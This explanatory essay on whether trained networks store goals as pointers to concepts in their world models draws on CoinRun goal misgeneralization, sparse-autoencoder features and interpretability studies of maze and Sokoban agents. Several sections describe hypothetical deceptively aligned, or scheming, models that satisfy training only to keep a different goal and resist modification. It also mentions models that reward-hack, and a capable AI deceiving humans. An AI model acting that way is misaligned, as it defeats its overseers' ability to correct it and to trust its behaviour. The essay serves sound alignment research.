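# Learned goals as pointers to concepts a model already has, and whether its vocabulary limits its possible goals

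## Goals, world models and features in a trained network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm starts with random weights, scores what the network does, and changes the weights a little at a time to improve the score. The rule for computing the score is called the training objective. In reinforcement learning, for example, the network controls an agent in an environment, often a video game, and the training objective is the reward the agent collects.

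A trained network may act as though it pursues something, which is called its learned goal. This goal may differ from the training objective, because training adjusts the weights according to how the network's actions score and doesn't directly set the goal behind them. AI safety researchers want to know which goals a given network could have learned, since a capable system with the wrong goal could do harm competently. The answer depends partly on how the network stores a goal. It might store a full description of what it pursues, or only a pointer, which is a short reference to a concept it already uses to understand the world.

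Much of the vocabulary in this area comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They call the training objective the "base objective" and the learned goal the "mesa-objective", but they say a network has a mesa-objective only if it searches through options and ranks them by a criterion it explicitly represents. They also define a "behavioural objective" as the goal an observer would infer from behaviour alone. Even a bottle cap trivially has one, so a behavioural objective by itself is poor evidence of a stored goal.

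### A coin at the end of the level

The standard illustration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of a level, has to get past obstacles, and earns a reward only for collecting the single coin at the far right. A program generates as many levels as needed, and an agent trained on enough of them has to learn to play.

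In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still avoided enemies and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills in new levels but doesn't pursue the intended goal, in this case getting the coin.

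The coin had little effect on the agent's behavior. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random position. The agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that ignores the coin and moves right, right-and-up or right-and-down at random picked it up in 55.50%, because a character running through a level often runs into the coin on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the 3.63-point gap comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall repeatedly with the coin in plain view behind it.

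During training, "get the coin", "reach the wall" and "move right" all earned the full reward. The last two are rival goals, meaning candidate learned goals that fit the observed behaviour as well as the intended one does. To tell these two apart, Langosco and colleagues tested the agent with an end wall it could pass through. An agent whose goal was the wall should stop there or come back to it. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

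The agent had two components, an "actor" that chose moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions at the wall, whether or not a coin was there, so the agent's moves and its reward estimates fitted different goals. Langosco and colleagues also state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The agent may have had only a strong tendency to go right, with no stored objective.

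### Why good behaviour leaves the goal open

The failure in CoinRun is easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports an independent replication in which spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to make the agent pursue coins anywhere. But people will only think to move the coin if they realize that the agent might learn to move right instead, and a richer environment will allow many such unintended goals that nobody has thought of.

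Hubinger and colleagues call the general problem unidentifiability. Their simplest example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so the training data fit "reach a door" and "reach something red" equally well. In their second example, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. The training data show that the light is what gets rewarded, because the reward arrives with the light and not with the press. Yet an agent that maximises button presses and an agent that maximises lamplight will act identically, and training selects on actions. Information that distinguishes the two goals can therefore be present in the training environment without affecting which one the agent learns.

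Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that trained agents had largely consistent preferences among objects they had not been trained on. Without such consistency, there would be little use in saying that an agent had learned a goal. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, some on one target and most on two in succession, and then offered each agent every pairing of 24 objects, 276 in all. Training had not rewarded any particular choice between two unfamiliar objects. They then gave each object a single score per agent, like a chess rating, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairings held back for testing. Preferences from the first stage of training also tended to survive the second.

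Which of the competing features an agent will follow is harder to predict. Shape generally mattered more than colour to Brown and Young's agents. Colour mattered more in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. One could hardly have predicted both results by assuming that agents follow "the simpler feature".

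The same gap can appear in language models, at least when researchers deliberately create it. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first taught a small model to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answers questions marked A and refuses those marked B, and Bob does the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers on A-questions only. Accuracy on A-questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B-questions fell from 40% to zero, although the questions under the two labels were identical. The set-up is artificial and concerns ready-made response patterns more than goals, but it shows that success in training does not always determine how a model behaves elsewhere, even when the model has lost no ability.

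This is why a limited list of candidates is appealing. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm that took observations from 50 of the altered levels, with no reward information, and produced two hypotheses about what training had rewarded, corresponding to the coin and the right-hand end. Because there were only two, a person who saw one picture for each could pick the right one with a single answer. After further training on that choice, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels.

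### World models and concepts

One suggested way to list candidate goals for a network more complicated than a CoinRun agent is to look at what the network knows. A network's world model is the part of its knowledge that represents how the world is and works. Usage of the term varies a good deal, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) tries to define a minimal version. Its example is a network controlling a robot vacuum cleaner whose camera sees a living room. If some simple function of the network's internal activity gives the robot's position on a floor plan, and the network computes the robot's movements from that position, then the network has and uses a world model of the room. Good performance alone is not enough, because a program could predict every board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and it would be odd to say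 that the table models the game. The network also hasn't learned a world model if the same simple function could get the position on the floor plan directly from the camera image, because the position was then already easy to read from the data.

The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to continue sequences of moves in the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) presents evidence that the network represents the board internally and that this representation causally affects its predictions. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player whose turn it is, and that simple arithmetic on the representation changes the network's behaviour accordingly.

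However, a network can represent something without using that representation. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) gave language models random walks over a hidden grid whose squares were named after fruit, then asked which fruit lay two steps to the right of another. The researchers could recover the grid from the models' internal activity about equally well with or without worked examples from other grids in the prompt. But with the examples, the models answered better, and erasing the grid from their activity harmed their answers more. The same caution applies to goals, because a network can represent coins well without pursuing them.

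A concept here is something that the world model represents and can reuse across contexts, such as "coin" or "honesty". A network's vocabulary is the set of all its concepts. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain why training would produce concepts in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. A text may refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as San Francisco's most famous landmark, or in another language, and what comes next depends much more on the bridge than on the wording. A network that uses one internal representation for all these inputs will predict better than one that treats each phrasing separately.

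### Features and feature dictionaries

At any moment, the activity in one layer of a network is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a direction in this space that tends to stand for one concept. The further the point lies along the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction, the more strongly the network represents its input as related to the bridge. Single neurons rarely correspond to single concepts, and one proposed reason is superposition. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap. This works reasonably well as long as only a few features are active at once.

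A sparse autoencoder is a small second network used to find these directions. It is trained to rebuild the first network's activity as a weighted sum of directions from a large set, x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where x is the activity, b a constant, each d a direction and each f the strength of that direction on the current input. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activity and the total strength in use, which pushes most of the f's to zero. The resulting set of directions is called a feature dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, built three for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. In each, fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token (a word or part of one). One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images, and when the researchers forced it to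 ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Templeton and colleagues call their collection of features incomplete, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, treat dictionary entries as estimates of a network's features.

### Bits and description length

The last tool measures how much information it takes to specify something. Suppose two people share a numbered list of 1,024 items, and one wants to tell the other which item to pick. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining items, so ten answers are enough to leave one item, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Naming an item therefore takes ten bits.

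The description length of a thing is the number of bits in its shortest description in a given code. A thing can look complex and still have a short description. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a list of every turn on the way out of a long maze is long, but a general procedure for finding a way through any maze is fairly short.

Description length also depends on what the receiver already has. Sending a 16-by-16 black-and-white picture of a coin dot by dot takes 256 bits. If "coin" is already one of 1,024 concepts on a list the sender and receiver share, ten bits are enough. Ten bits are also enough for "honesty" if it is on the list, although it can't be drawn in 256 dots. Conditional description length is the number of bits still needed when the receiver already has some other information. For a learned goal, that information is the world model.

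These quantities matter because training seems to favour simple solutions. This bias is partly deliberate, as when developers penalise large weights, but networks also tend to fit simple functions to data without a penalty. Applied to goals, the bias makes the problem of rivals look severe. There are 2ⁿ − 1 strings of zeros and ones shorter than n bits, so if the intended goal takes 20 bits to write down, up to 1,048,575 shorter strings could each encode a simpler rival. This is only an upper bound, because many of those strings will mean nothing or will encode goals that fail in training. Hubinger and colleagues use this reasoning when they remark that, if length in bits decides how easily training reaches an objective, ruling out every easier rival gets exponentially harder as the intended objective gets more complex.

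### Two claims about stored goals

That argument measures a goal by its own length, which the coin example suggests may be the wrong measure. The 2019 paper already mentions that training might modify a network's objective so that it "points to" information in the network's model of the world. Evan Hubinger developed the idea in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, with CoinRun as the running example. Early in training, the agent relies on a coin detector that makes mistakes. Meanwhile, its world model improves until it represents what training rewards more accurately than the detector does. Training can then raise the score by replacing the detector with a pointer to the relevant part of the world model.

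In the talk, Hubinger compares goals by dividing a network into a world model, a procedure for finding ways to achieve things, and an objective. He does not insist that real networks look like this. Under this division, every capable network needs much the same world model and procedure, so candidate networks differ in complexity mainly because of their objectives.

The first claim to test, which generalises from this, is that trained networks store their goals as pointers to concepts they already have. If so, a preference for simplicity limits the length of the pointer but barely constrains the complexity of the concept it points to. "Get the coin" and "be honest" might take a network about the same amount of space to store. Using pointers would save space for both intended goals and rival goals.

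The second claim, the vocabulary bound, is that a network's vocabulary limits its possible goals because every goal has to point at a concept in it. If so, someone with a good feature dictionary could look for rival goals by searching its entries, or whatever combinations of entries a pointer can express. The first claim isn't enough to establish this, because a network that usually stores goals as pointers might sometimes store one in full, separately from its world model. The bound holds only if that never happens.

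## What it means for a goal to point at a concept

Both claims depend on the difference between a goal that refers to a concept and one that spells out its own content. Suppose a network is divided, as in Hubinger's talk, into a world model and a separate goal component that scores the outcomes the network predicts. The world model takes an input x and computes a quantity c, such as the probability that a certain object is a coin. It uses c for many purposes, including prediction and planning.

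The goal component holds a pointer if it gets its score by reading c. The score is then g(c(x)), where g is a simple rule such as "more is better". The goal component only has to store g and whatever picks c out from everything else the world model computes. The goal component holds a standalone specification if it has its own function, d, that works out from the input whether something is a coin. The score is then g(d(x)), computed without c. If c and d agree on every training input, the two agents will act alike during training.

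The edit-the-concept test distinguishes a pointer from a standalone specification by replacing c with another function, c′, that responds to gems, while leaving the goal component unchanged. An agent with a pointer then scores outcomes by g(c′(x)) and pursues gems, whereas an agent with a standalone specification still scores them by g(d(x)) and pursues coins.

Many goals would presumably be part pointer and part standalone. A goal component might read "yellow" and "round" from the world model and combine them itself. Editing "coin" would then change nothing, while editing "yellow" would change a lot. That goal is standalone with respect to "coin" but contains a pointer to "yellow", so we always have to specify which concept we are testing.

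### Running the test

An agent uses its world model for planning as well as for scoring, so some results are ambiguous. After the edit, an agent with its own coin detector may miss coins only because it can no longer predict where they will be. Skilful pursuit of gems is much better evidence of a pointer than a failure to get coins, because a damaged planner wouldn't produce it. If the agent's behaviour doesn't change, the result is also ambiguous, because the network may have several copies of the concept and the edit may have missed the one that the goal component reads.

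Researchers can build a pointer on purpose. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a small add-on trained to turn a sentence into a goal for a planner, without retraining the planner's world model. The system succeeded in 84% of navigation trials, compared with 100% when the planner received its goal as an image. When the researchers swapped the positions of the zone named in the sentence and a decoy, the system followed the named zone. This test is weaker than editing the concept, because it changes only the scene, but it shows that the sentence didn't just stand for a fixed location. It isn't evidence that ordinary training would produce a pointer on its own.

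One can try to edit a language model's world model by training it on documents. *Taken out of context* (2023) trains GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German, and tests whether GPT-3 acts on a description when a prompt only names the chatbot. If it did, its behaviour would depend on a stored fact that someone could change. Standard fine-tuning mostly failed, with accuracy of at most 6% compared to 2% for the original model, although GPT-3 did act on the descriptions in other versions of the experiment. A network can therefore learn the text of a fact without the fact affecting its behaviour.

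Changing a belief that a model already has may be harder. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) added synthetic documents to a model's training data that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring of a task) as acceptable, then trained the model on tasks where it could reward hack. The models described reward hacking favourably but still became broadly misaligned after learning to do it. Presenting reward hacking as acceptable during the later training did prevent this. Jose and Stastny found that such documents steer later generalisation predictably when they add a new association, but unpredictably when they have to override an old one. Anyone who checked such an edit only by questioning the model would have thought it had worked, and might have wrongly concluded that the model's behaviour didn't depend on the edited concept.

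### Internalizing, modelling and pointing

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways a network can take in its training objective, a distinction they credit to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In internalization, training adjusts the network's learned goal until it matches the objective. In modelling, the network learns the objective as a fact about the world, for example by inferring it from its input, and its goal can stay the same.

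"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes three possible outcomes of long training on varied tasks, when a network can only do well by acting on the whole training objective. One is internalization, which produces what the paper calls an internally aligned network. Another is that the network models the objective but satisfies it only as a means to a different, longer-term goal. The paper calls this deceptive alignment, and others call it scheming. The third is that the network models the objective and training then modifies its goal to "point to" that model. The world model supplies the goal's content, and training only has to connect the goal to it. The paper calls such a network corrigibly aligned. "Corrigible" usually describes a system that lets people correct it, but the paper notes that this network may be corrigible only with respect to the training objective, not to what its programmers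 intended.

A goal can point at the training objective only if the world model already represents that objective. Hubinger and colleagues think this makes corrigible alignment precarious. A network with such a representation is likely to start scheming if it also has a goal that extends across training updates and expects the threat of modification to end. It then behaves as a corrigibly aligned network would, so training puts little pressure on its goal to point at that representation.

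The 2019 paper mostly treats pointing as a way for a network to get the right goal. Hubinger corrected this in *More variations on pseudo-alignment*, where corrigible alignment covers any pointer to the training objective, including one that goes through an unreliable proxy. So whether a network stores its goal as a pointer is a separate question from whether the goal is right. For example, an agent that runs to the end of every CoinRun level might have a good pointer to "right-hand wall", even though the intended goal was the coin.

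A reader commenting under that essay objects that "point to" is vague. Suppose a network takes 10 billion bits to write down, and flipping a particular 100 of them would make it pursue a very different objective just as capably. It seems that such a network could still have internalized its objective, since reversing one sign in a standalone specification might turn an agent that seeks coins into one that avoids them. A small change to the goal component can therefore redirect an agent whether or not it uses a pointer. The edit-the-concept test avoids this problem by changing the world model and leaving the goal component alone.

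### Christ, Luther and Pascal

Hubinger returned to these possibilities in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher. In the analogy, the Christian God wants people to follow the Bible, and three men do so perfectly. Jesus Christ wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, and studies it carefully to learn what that is. Blaise Pascal would rather get on with his own studies, but follows the Bible to avoid going to hell. The three men represent internally, corrigibly and deceptively aligned models, respectively. All three kinds of model fully understand what training rewards and do it every time, so we can't tell them apart by their behaviour in training. Hubinger tries to predict which one training would produce, partly by considering which is simplest.

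The distinction between a pointer and a standalone specification doesn't match the division between these classes, since Pascal's own goal might also be a pointer. In Hubinger's account of how scheming could arise, an agent learns a crude goal early in training, such as getting gold coins, and training then extends that goal into the indefinite future. An agent that understands its situation will then do what training rewards now in order to get coins later. Its score is the same whether it cares about coins, stamps or paperclips, so training stops changing what it cares about. The agent has a detailed concept of what its developers want, but its goal points at a different concept.

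Scheming also complicates the edit-the-concept test. If someone changes a scheming model's beliefs about what training rewards, its behaviour will change immediately, because it uses those beliefs to decide how to act. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model's goal points at the training objective. Hubinger regards this responsiveness as an advantage of scheming in training, since a scheming model acts on everything it knows about the objective, while a corrigibly aligned model with a slightly wrong pointer does not. To tell the two kinds of goal apart, the researcher would also have to change the model's beliefs about whether training is still going on.

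### Direct pointers and pointers by description

Hubinger's example of a slightly wrong pointer is a duckling that has to learn to care about its mother. It has no built-in model of what a mother is, so it cares about the first thing it sees after hatching, which is usually its mother. If the first thing it sees is a human, it will go on caring about the human even after it learns which duck its mother is. The duckling may have an accurate concept of its mother by then, but its goal doesn't refer to that concept.

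A direct pointer picks out a concept itself, such as "mother" or "coin". A pointer by description picks out whatever fits a condition, and the network has to use its world model to identify it. Hubinger's examples include "whatever this human says" and "whatever Bob the head of the company says". Many such descriptions pick out the same thing during training but different things later, so training needs many corrections to arrive at the right one.

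In the edit-the-concept test, a null result for one concept is weak evidence that a goal has a standalone specification, because the goal may point at a different representation. Changing the duckling's concept of a mother would not affect whom it follows, but changing its memory of what it saw first would.

Developers may also be unable to reward the right thing directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes variables that someone can observe from latent ones, which they can only infer. Neptune, for example, was latent for most astronomers but observable for Johann Galle, who had a telescope. The paper points out that a training objective can't depend directly on variables that are latent for the developers. Honesty depends on what the model believes, and developers who can't observe that have to reward answers that look honest to them. A goal of "whatever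 the evaluators will take to be honest" would then score at least as well as "honesty", so training could produce that goal even in a model with a very good concept of honesty.

### What the concept itself refers to

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, uses "pointer" differently, for the relation between a concept and what it stands for in the world. In *The Pointers Problem*, he models a person as an agent that maximises expected utility, a numerical measure of how well things go by that person's standards. The person's world model has observed variables, such as the light reaching their eyes, and many more latent ones, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. Human values are mostly about the latent variables. People want others to be happy, not just look happy, and can want this even for strangers whose happiness they will never find out about.

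A latent variable belongs to a particular world model. Someone may value the happiness of ghosts, and their goals can refer to the concept "ghost" even though nothing in the world corresponds to it. Wentworth's pointers problem is to determine which variables in the world, or in another agent's world model, correspond to the latent variables in a given world model, and what "correspond" means. He expects some concepts to correspond to something in the world. "Tree" seems to describe a pattern that exists independently of people, because examining one tree tells you something about others, and an alien could notice that too.

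An AI that is supposed to promote a person's values must choose between the person's world model, which may be wrong, and its own better model, in which the things the person values may be undefined. Asking the person to rank outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds, and they give low rankings to worlds where the news shows mass graves. The AI concludes that people prefer massacres that stay out of the news.

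To pursue what people mean by "honesty", a network needs a concept that matches theirs, and its goal has to point at that concept. Wentworth's problem is about the first requirement. Current language models make it fairly plausible that a capable AI will know what people mean by their words. That would put the concept in its world model, which is modelling in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, but would not by itself make the AI's goal point at it.

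Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that a match is guaranteed under certain conditions. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must satisfy mediation, which means that it accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so that they are independent once its value is known. Alice's variable also satisfies redundancy if either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine it. A variable with both properties is a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can determine the temperature from either of two well-separated portions of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one portion don't help you predict the details of the other.

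The theorem is that Bob's variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's if and only if Alice's is a natural latent. X₁ and X₂ each reveal the temperature, so it is something they have in common. Bob's variable accounts for everything they have in common, so it must determine the temperature. The converse holds because Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable is a function of both only if it satisfies redundancy. Both directions still hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

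The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't limit how complicated it is, so it doesn't guarantee that a short pointer will be enough. For example, suppose Bob's variable is X₁, the full microscopic state of one portion of gas. That state determines the temperature, but Bob has no ready-made concept of temperature, so a goal about temperature would have to include the calculation. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and in many cases no natural latent exists.

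Wentworth and Lorell's worked examples are mostly gases, dogs and biased coins. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes them for rarely discussing anything as fuzzy as friendship or goodness, though human values are largely about such things. A reader commenting on it suggests honesty as a test case and asks whether a much more capable mind would still have the concept. People who put out ant traps deceive the ants, but hardly anyone would call them dishonest, perhaps because people don't regard ants as agents they communicate with. A superhuman AI might regard humans the same way, and so not consider it dishonest to deceive them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls natural latents "a first answer" to whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours can't express, which seems about right.

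### A coin detector and the concept of a coin

Suppose four agents collect coins in training. The first has a coin detector in its goal component. The second has a goal component that points directly to its concept "coin". The third pursues whatever raises its score, and believes that coins do. The fourth, which would have to be far more capable than any CoinRun agent, wants stamps and collects coins so that training won't change that goal. In the 2019 paper's terms, the agent with the detector has internalized its goal, while the agent that wants stamps has only modelled the training objective.

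The table lists what each agent should pursue after each of three edits to its world model, assuming the edit works and the agent's belief about the score refers to the same concept "coin".

| What the agent's goal component holds | "Coin" now responds to gems | It believes gems raise the score, and coins don't | It believes training and scoring are over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own coin detector | Coins | Coins | Coins |
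| Pointer to "coin" | Gems | Coins | Coins |
| Pointer to "whatever raises the score" | Gems | Gems | Nothing in particular |
| Pointer to "stamps" (scheming) | Gems | Gems | Stamps |

Editing "coin" separates only the agent with the detector from the rest. The second edit is needed to identify the direct pointer, and the third to identify the scheming agent.

World models also change without anyone editing them. Suppose an agent learns that some of the coins it has been chasing are only painted on the background, and its existing "coin" concept changes so that it no longer responds to painted ones. An agent with a direct pointer to that concept will stop chasing them with no change to its goal component, but the agent with the detector will keep chasing them until training corrects the detector. Hubinger gives this as a reason training might replace a detector with a pointer, though he thinks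 scheming is an easier way for training to get the same benefit.

The network might instead form two new concepts, "collectable coin" and "painted coin", and stop using the old one. A direct pointer could then still point to the old representation, which no longer tracks anything, or training could move it to either new concept or both. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a more drastic version. An agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its goal no longer has a definite meaning, and the agent can't plan until the goal has one again.

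de Blanc's proposal is to translate the goal by finding the best match between the old model and the new one. In his test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that there are five positions. de Blanc looked for a mapping between the two models under which the same moves lead to matching positions and matching positions look alike. A computer search from ten random starting points found several candidates, and the best one matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle position about equally between the two old ones next to it. Under this mapping the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end and gives no value to any other position. de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it is impractical for large models.

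The corridor is an easy case because its right-hand end looks and behaves as it did before. The two new kinds of coin do not match the old concept equally well. Painted coins look like what the agent used to call a coin, but only collectable coins behave like it. de Blanc's criterion counts both appearance and behaviour, so the result would depend on how heavily each mismatch is weighted, and the agent could still give some value to painted coins after the translation.

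## Whether a network has a part that reads a goal

The edit-the-concept test, like Hubinger's talk, assumes that a network has a goal component separate from its world model and its procedure for achieving goals. In *Simplicity arguments* (2023), part of a report on scheming, Joe Carlsmith calls this component the "goal slot". In the strongest version of this picture, if someone changed what is in the slot, the rest of the network would immediately pursue the new goal as well as it pursued the old one.

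Real networks may be nothing like this, since nothing in the training procedure reserves some of the weights for a goal.

### Goals as patterns in behaviour

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (AI Optimists, 2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the idea of a goal slot. They mainly argue against the claim that training will probably produce schemers because so many different goals could motivate scheming. Counting goals like this makes more sense if a network's goal comes first and explains its behaviour, a view they call goal realism. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that a network learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and that "goal" is just a word people use for some of the resulting patterns. If they are right, it may make little sense to ask whether a network stores its goal as a pointer or as a standalone specification, since it might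 store neither.

One of their arguments is that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from reusable modules. They quote Beren Millidge, who points out that a system ready to pursue any goal has to keep information its current goal doesn't need, and can't use shortcuts that only work for one goal. This is a good argument against a slot that could hold any goal. It is weaker against pointers, because a network could have one fixed connection from "coin" to its choice of actions and specialise in coins in every other way. Some networks also need to be able to pursue many different goals, such as language models, which developers train to do whatever task is in the prompt.

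Belrose and Pope also argue that a stored objective might tell us little about what a system does. They imagine a hospital planner that gets N plans from a language model, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. The planner's behaviour depends on which plans the language model tends to generate as well as on the classifier. If N is enormous, they expect the winner to be a plan that exploits the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than a cunning scheme to prevent lawsuits. But this classifier is a standalone specification with its own learned idea of a risky plan. A planner that used a good world model's concept of a lawsuit might make fewer such mistakes, though that concept could also be unreliable for extreme plans.

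Belrose and Pope's last argument concerns a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, and the small black dots it sees in its environment are usually flies, so evolution can't select for frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at black dots. Fodor took this to be a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think he was wrong to assume that the frog has a goal with such precise content. In their view, a system only needs to behave well in all the situations it is likely to meet. That seems right for a frog in its usual environment, but it helps less when the situations change, as they did for the CoinRun agent. Belrose and Pope agree that it is a major open question which learned patterns determine behavior in unfamiliar situations.

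Carlsmith replied in the discussion of the essay that explicitly represented goals do explain some human behaviour. For example, a person buys a flight to New York because they want to be there, and they represent both that goal and how the flight achieves it. The essay's defenders answered that they hadn't meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. The remaining disagreement is about whether the goal explains the behaviour or only summarises it, which for a given network is partly an empirical question. If the goal is only a summary, there should be no single thing inside the network that someone could edit to change it.

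### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Carlsmith also has doubts about the goal slot. *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* contrasts two ways of thinking about how a system could have goals. A clean system has a goal and a separate engine for achieving it, while a messy one pursues things through tangled machinery that doesn't separate the goal from the means of achieving it.

If goal-directedness is messy, comparing networks' complexity by their goals alone may give the wrong answer. A schemer has to work out why getting reward is useful and when to stop cooperating. Carlsmith points out that this reasoning might require extra weights outside any goal slot, so the schemer could be more complex overall even if its goal is simpler.

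A reader of Carlsmith's report asked what it would mean for a messy system to scheme. On one definition, the system has goal A but acts as if it had goal B until the time is right. On another, observers conclude from careful tests that it has goal B, but a new situation proves them wrong. A messy system could easily meet only the second definition. The CoinRun agent, which nobody thinks was scheming, comes close to doing so.

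Carlsmith also suggests a version of the pointer idea that doesn't need a slot. Training might repurpose the weights that already represent a concept, so that the concept starts to guide behaviour in a goal-like way. This could happen in a fairly messy network, and researchers can look for it by editing the network's representations and watching how its behaviour changes. However, they have to interpret the results carefully. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, identify technical and conceptual problems both with inferring goals from behaviour and with probing for them in a network's internal states.

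### A maze network with a movable target

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, examined an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split, always guessing that the agent would go to the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time. So the agent's choice of goal depended partly on the maze's layout.

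Halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out like a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of these channels tracked the cheese. They then replaced the activity in those channels with activity from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels seem to carry mostly the cheese's location but also something else. When they set just one of the 32,768 numbers to a high value, the agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

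The edit gave only partial control, and it worked less well the further the chosen square was from the route to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues measured this by the average probability (a geometric mean) that the agent gave to each correct step towards the chosen square. On 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, which suggests that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find.

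They also tried steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to a network's activity to shift its behaviour. Subtracting a "cheese vector" made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it did nothing. Adding a "top-right vector" had a strong effect, but subtracting it had none. These results would be surprising if the network had a single value for each goal that could simply be raised or lowered.

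It also isn't clear that the 11 channels belong to a world model. The agent had little use for the cheese's location except to go there, so the channels could just as well be a standalone cheese detector that the rest of the network follows. Finding a pointer requires a network that also uses the concept for something other than pursuing its goal.

### Plans and preferences in a Sokoban agent

Agents that plan are better candidates, because they have to predict as well as choose. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless move can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a Sokoban agent that had no built-in model of the game. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict from the network's activity where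 the agent would walk and which way it would push each box. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes got better when they made the agent wait before moving.

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one, and used the probes' directions to push the network towards planning the long route. This worked in 90% to 99% of attempts when the route was the agent's own, depending on the layer they edited, and in 56% to 81% when it was a box's route. Random directions worked on average in 28% to 34% of attempts for the agent's route and 4% to 32% for a box's. These results are strong evidence about the network's plans but weaker evidence about its goals, because the agent was still putting boxes on targets in every successful case.

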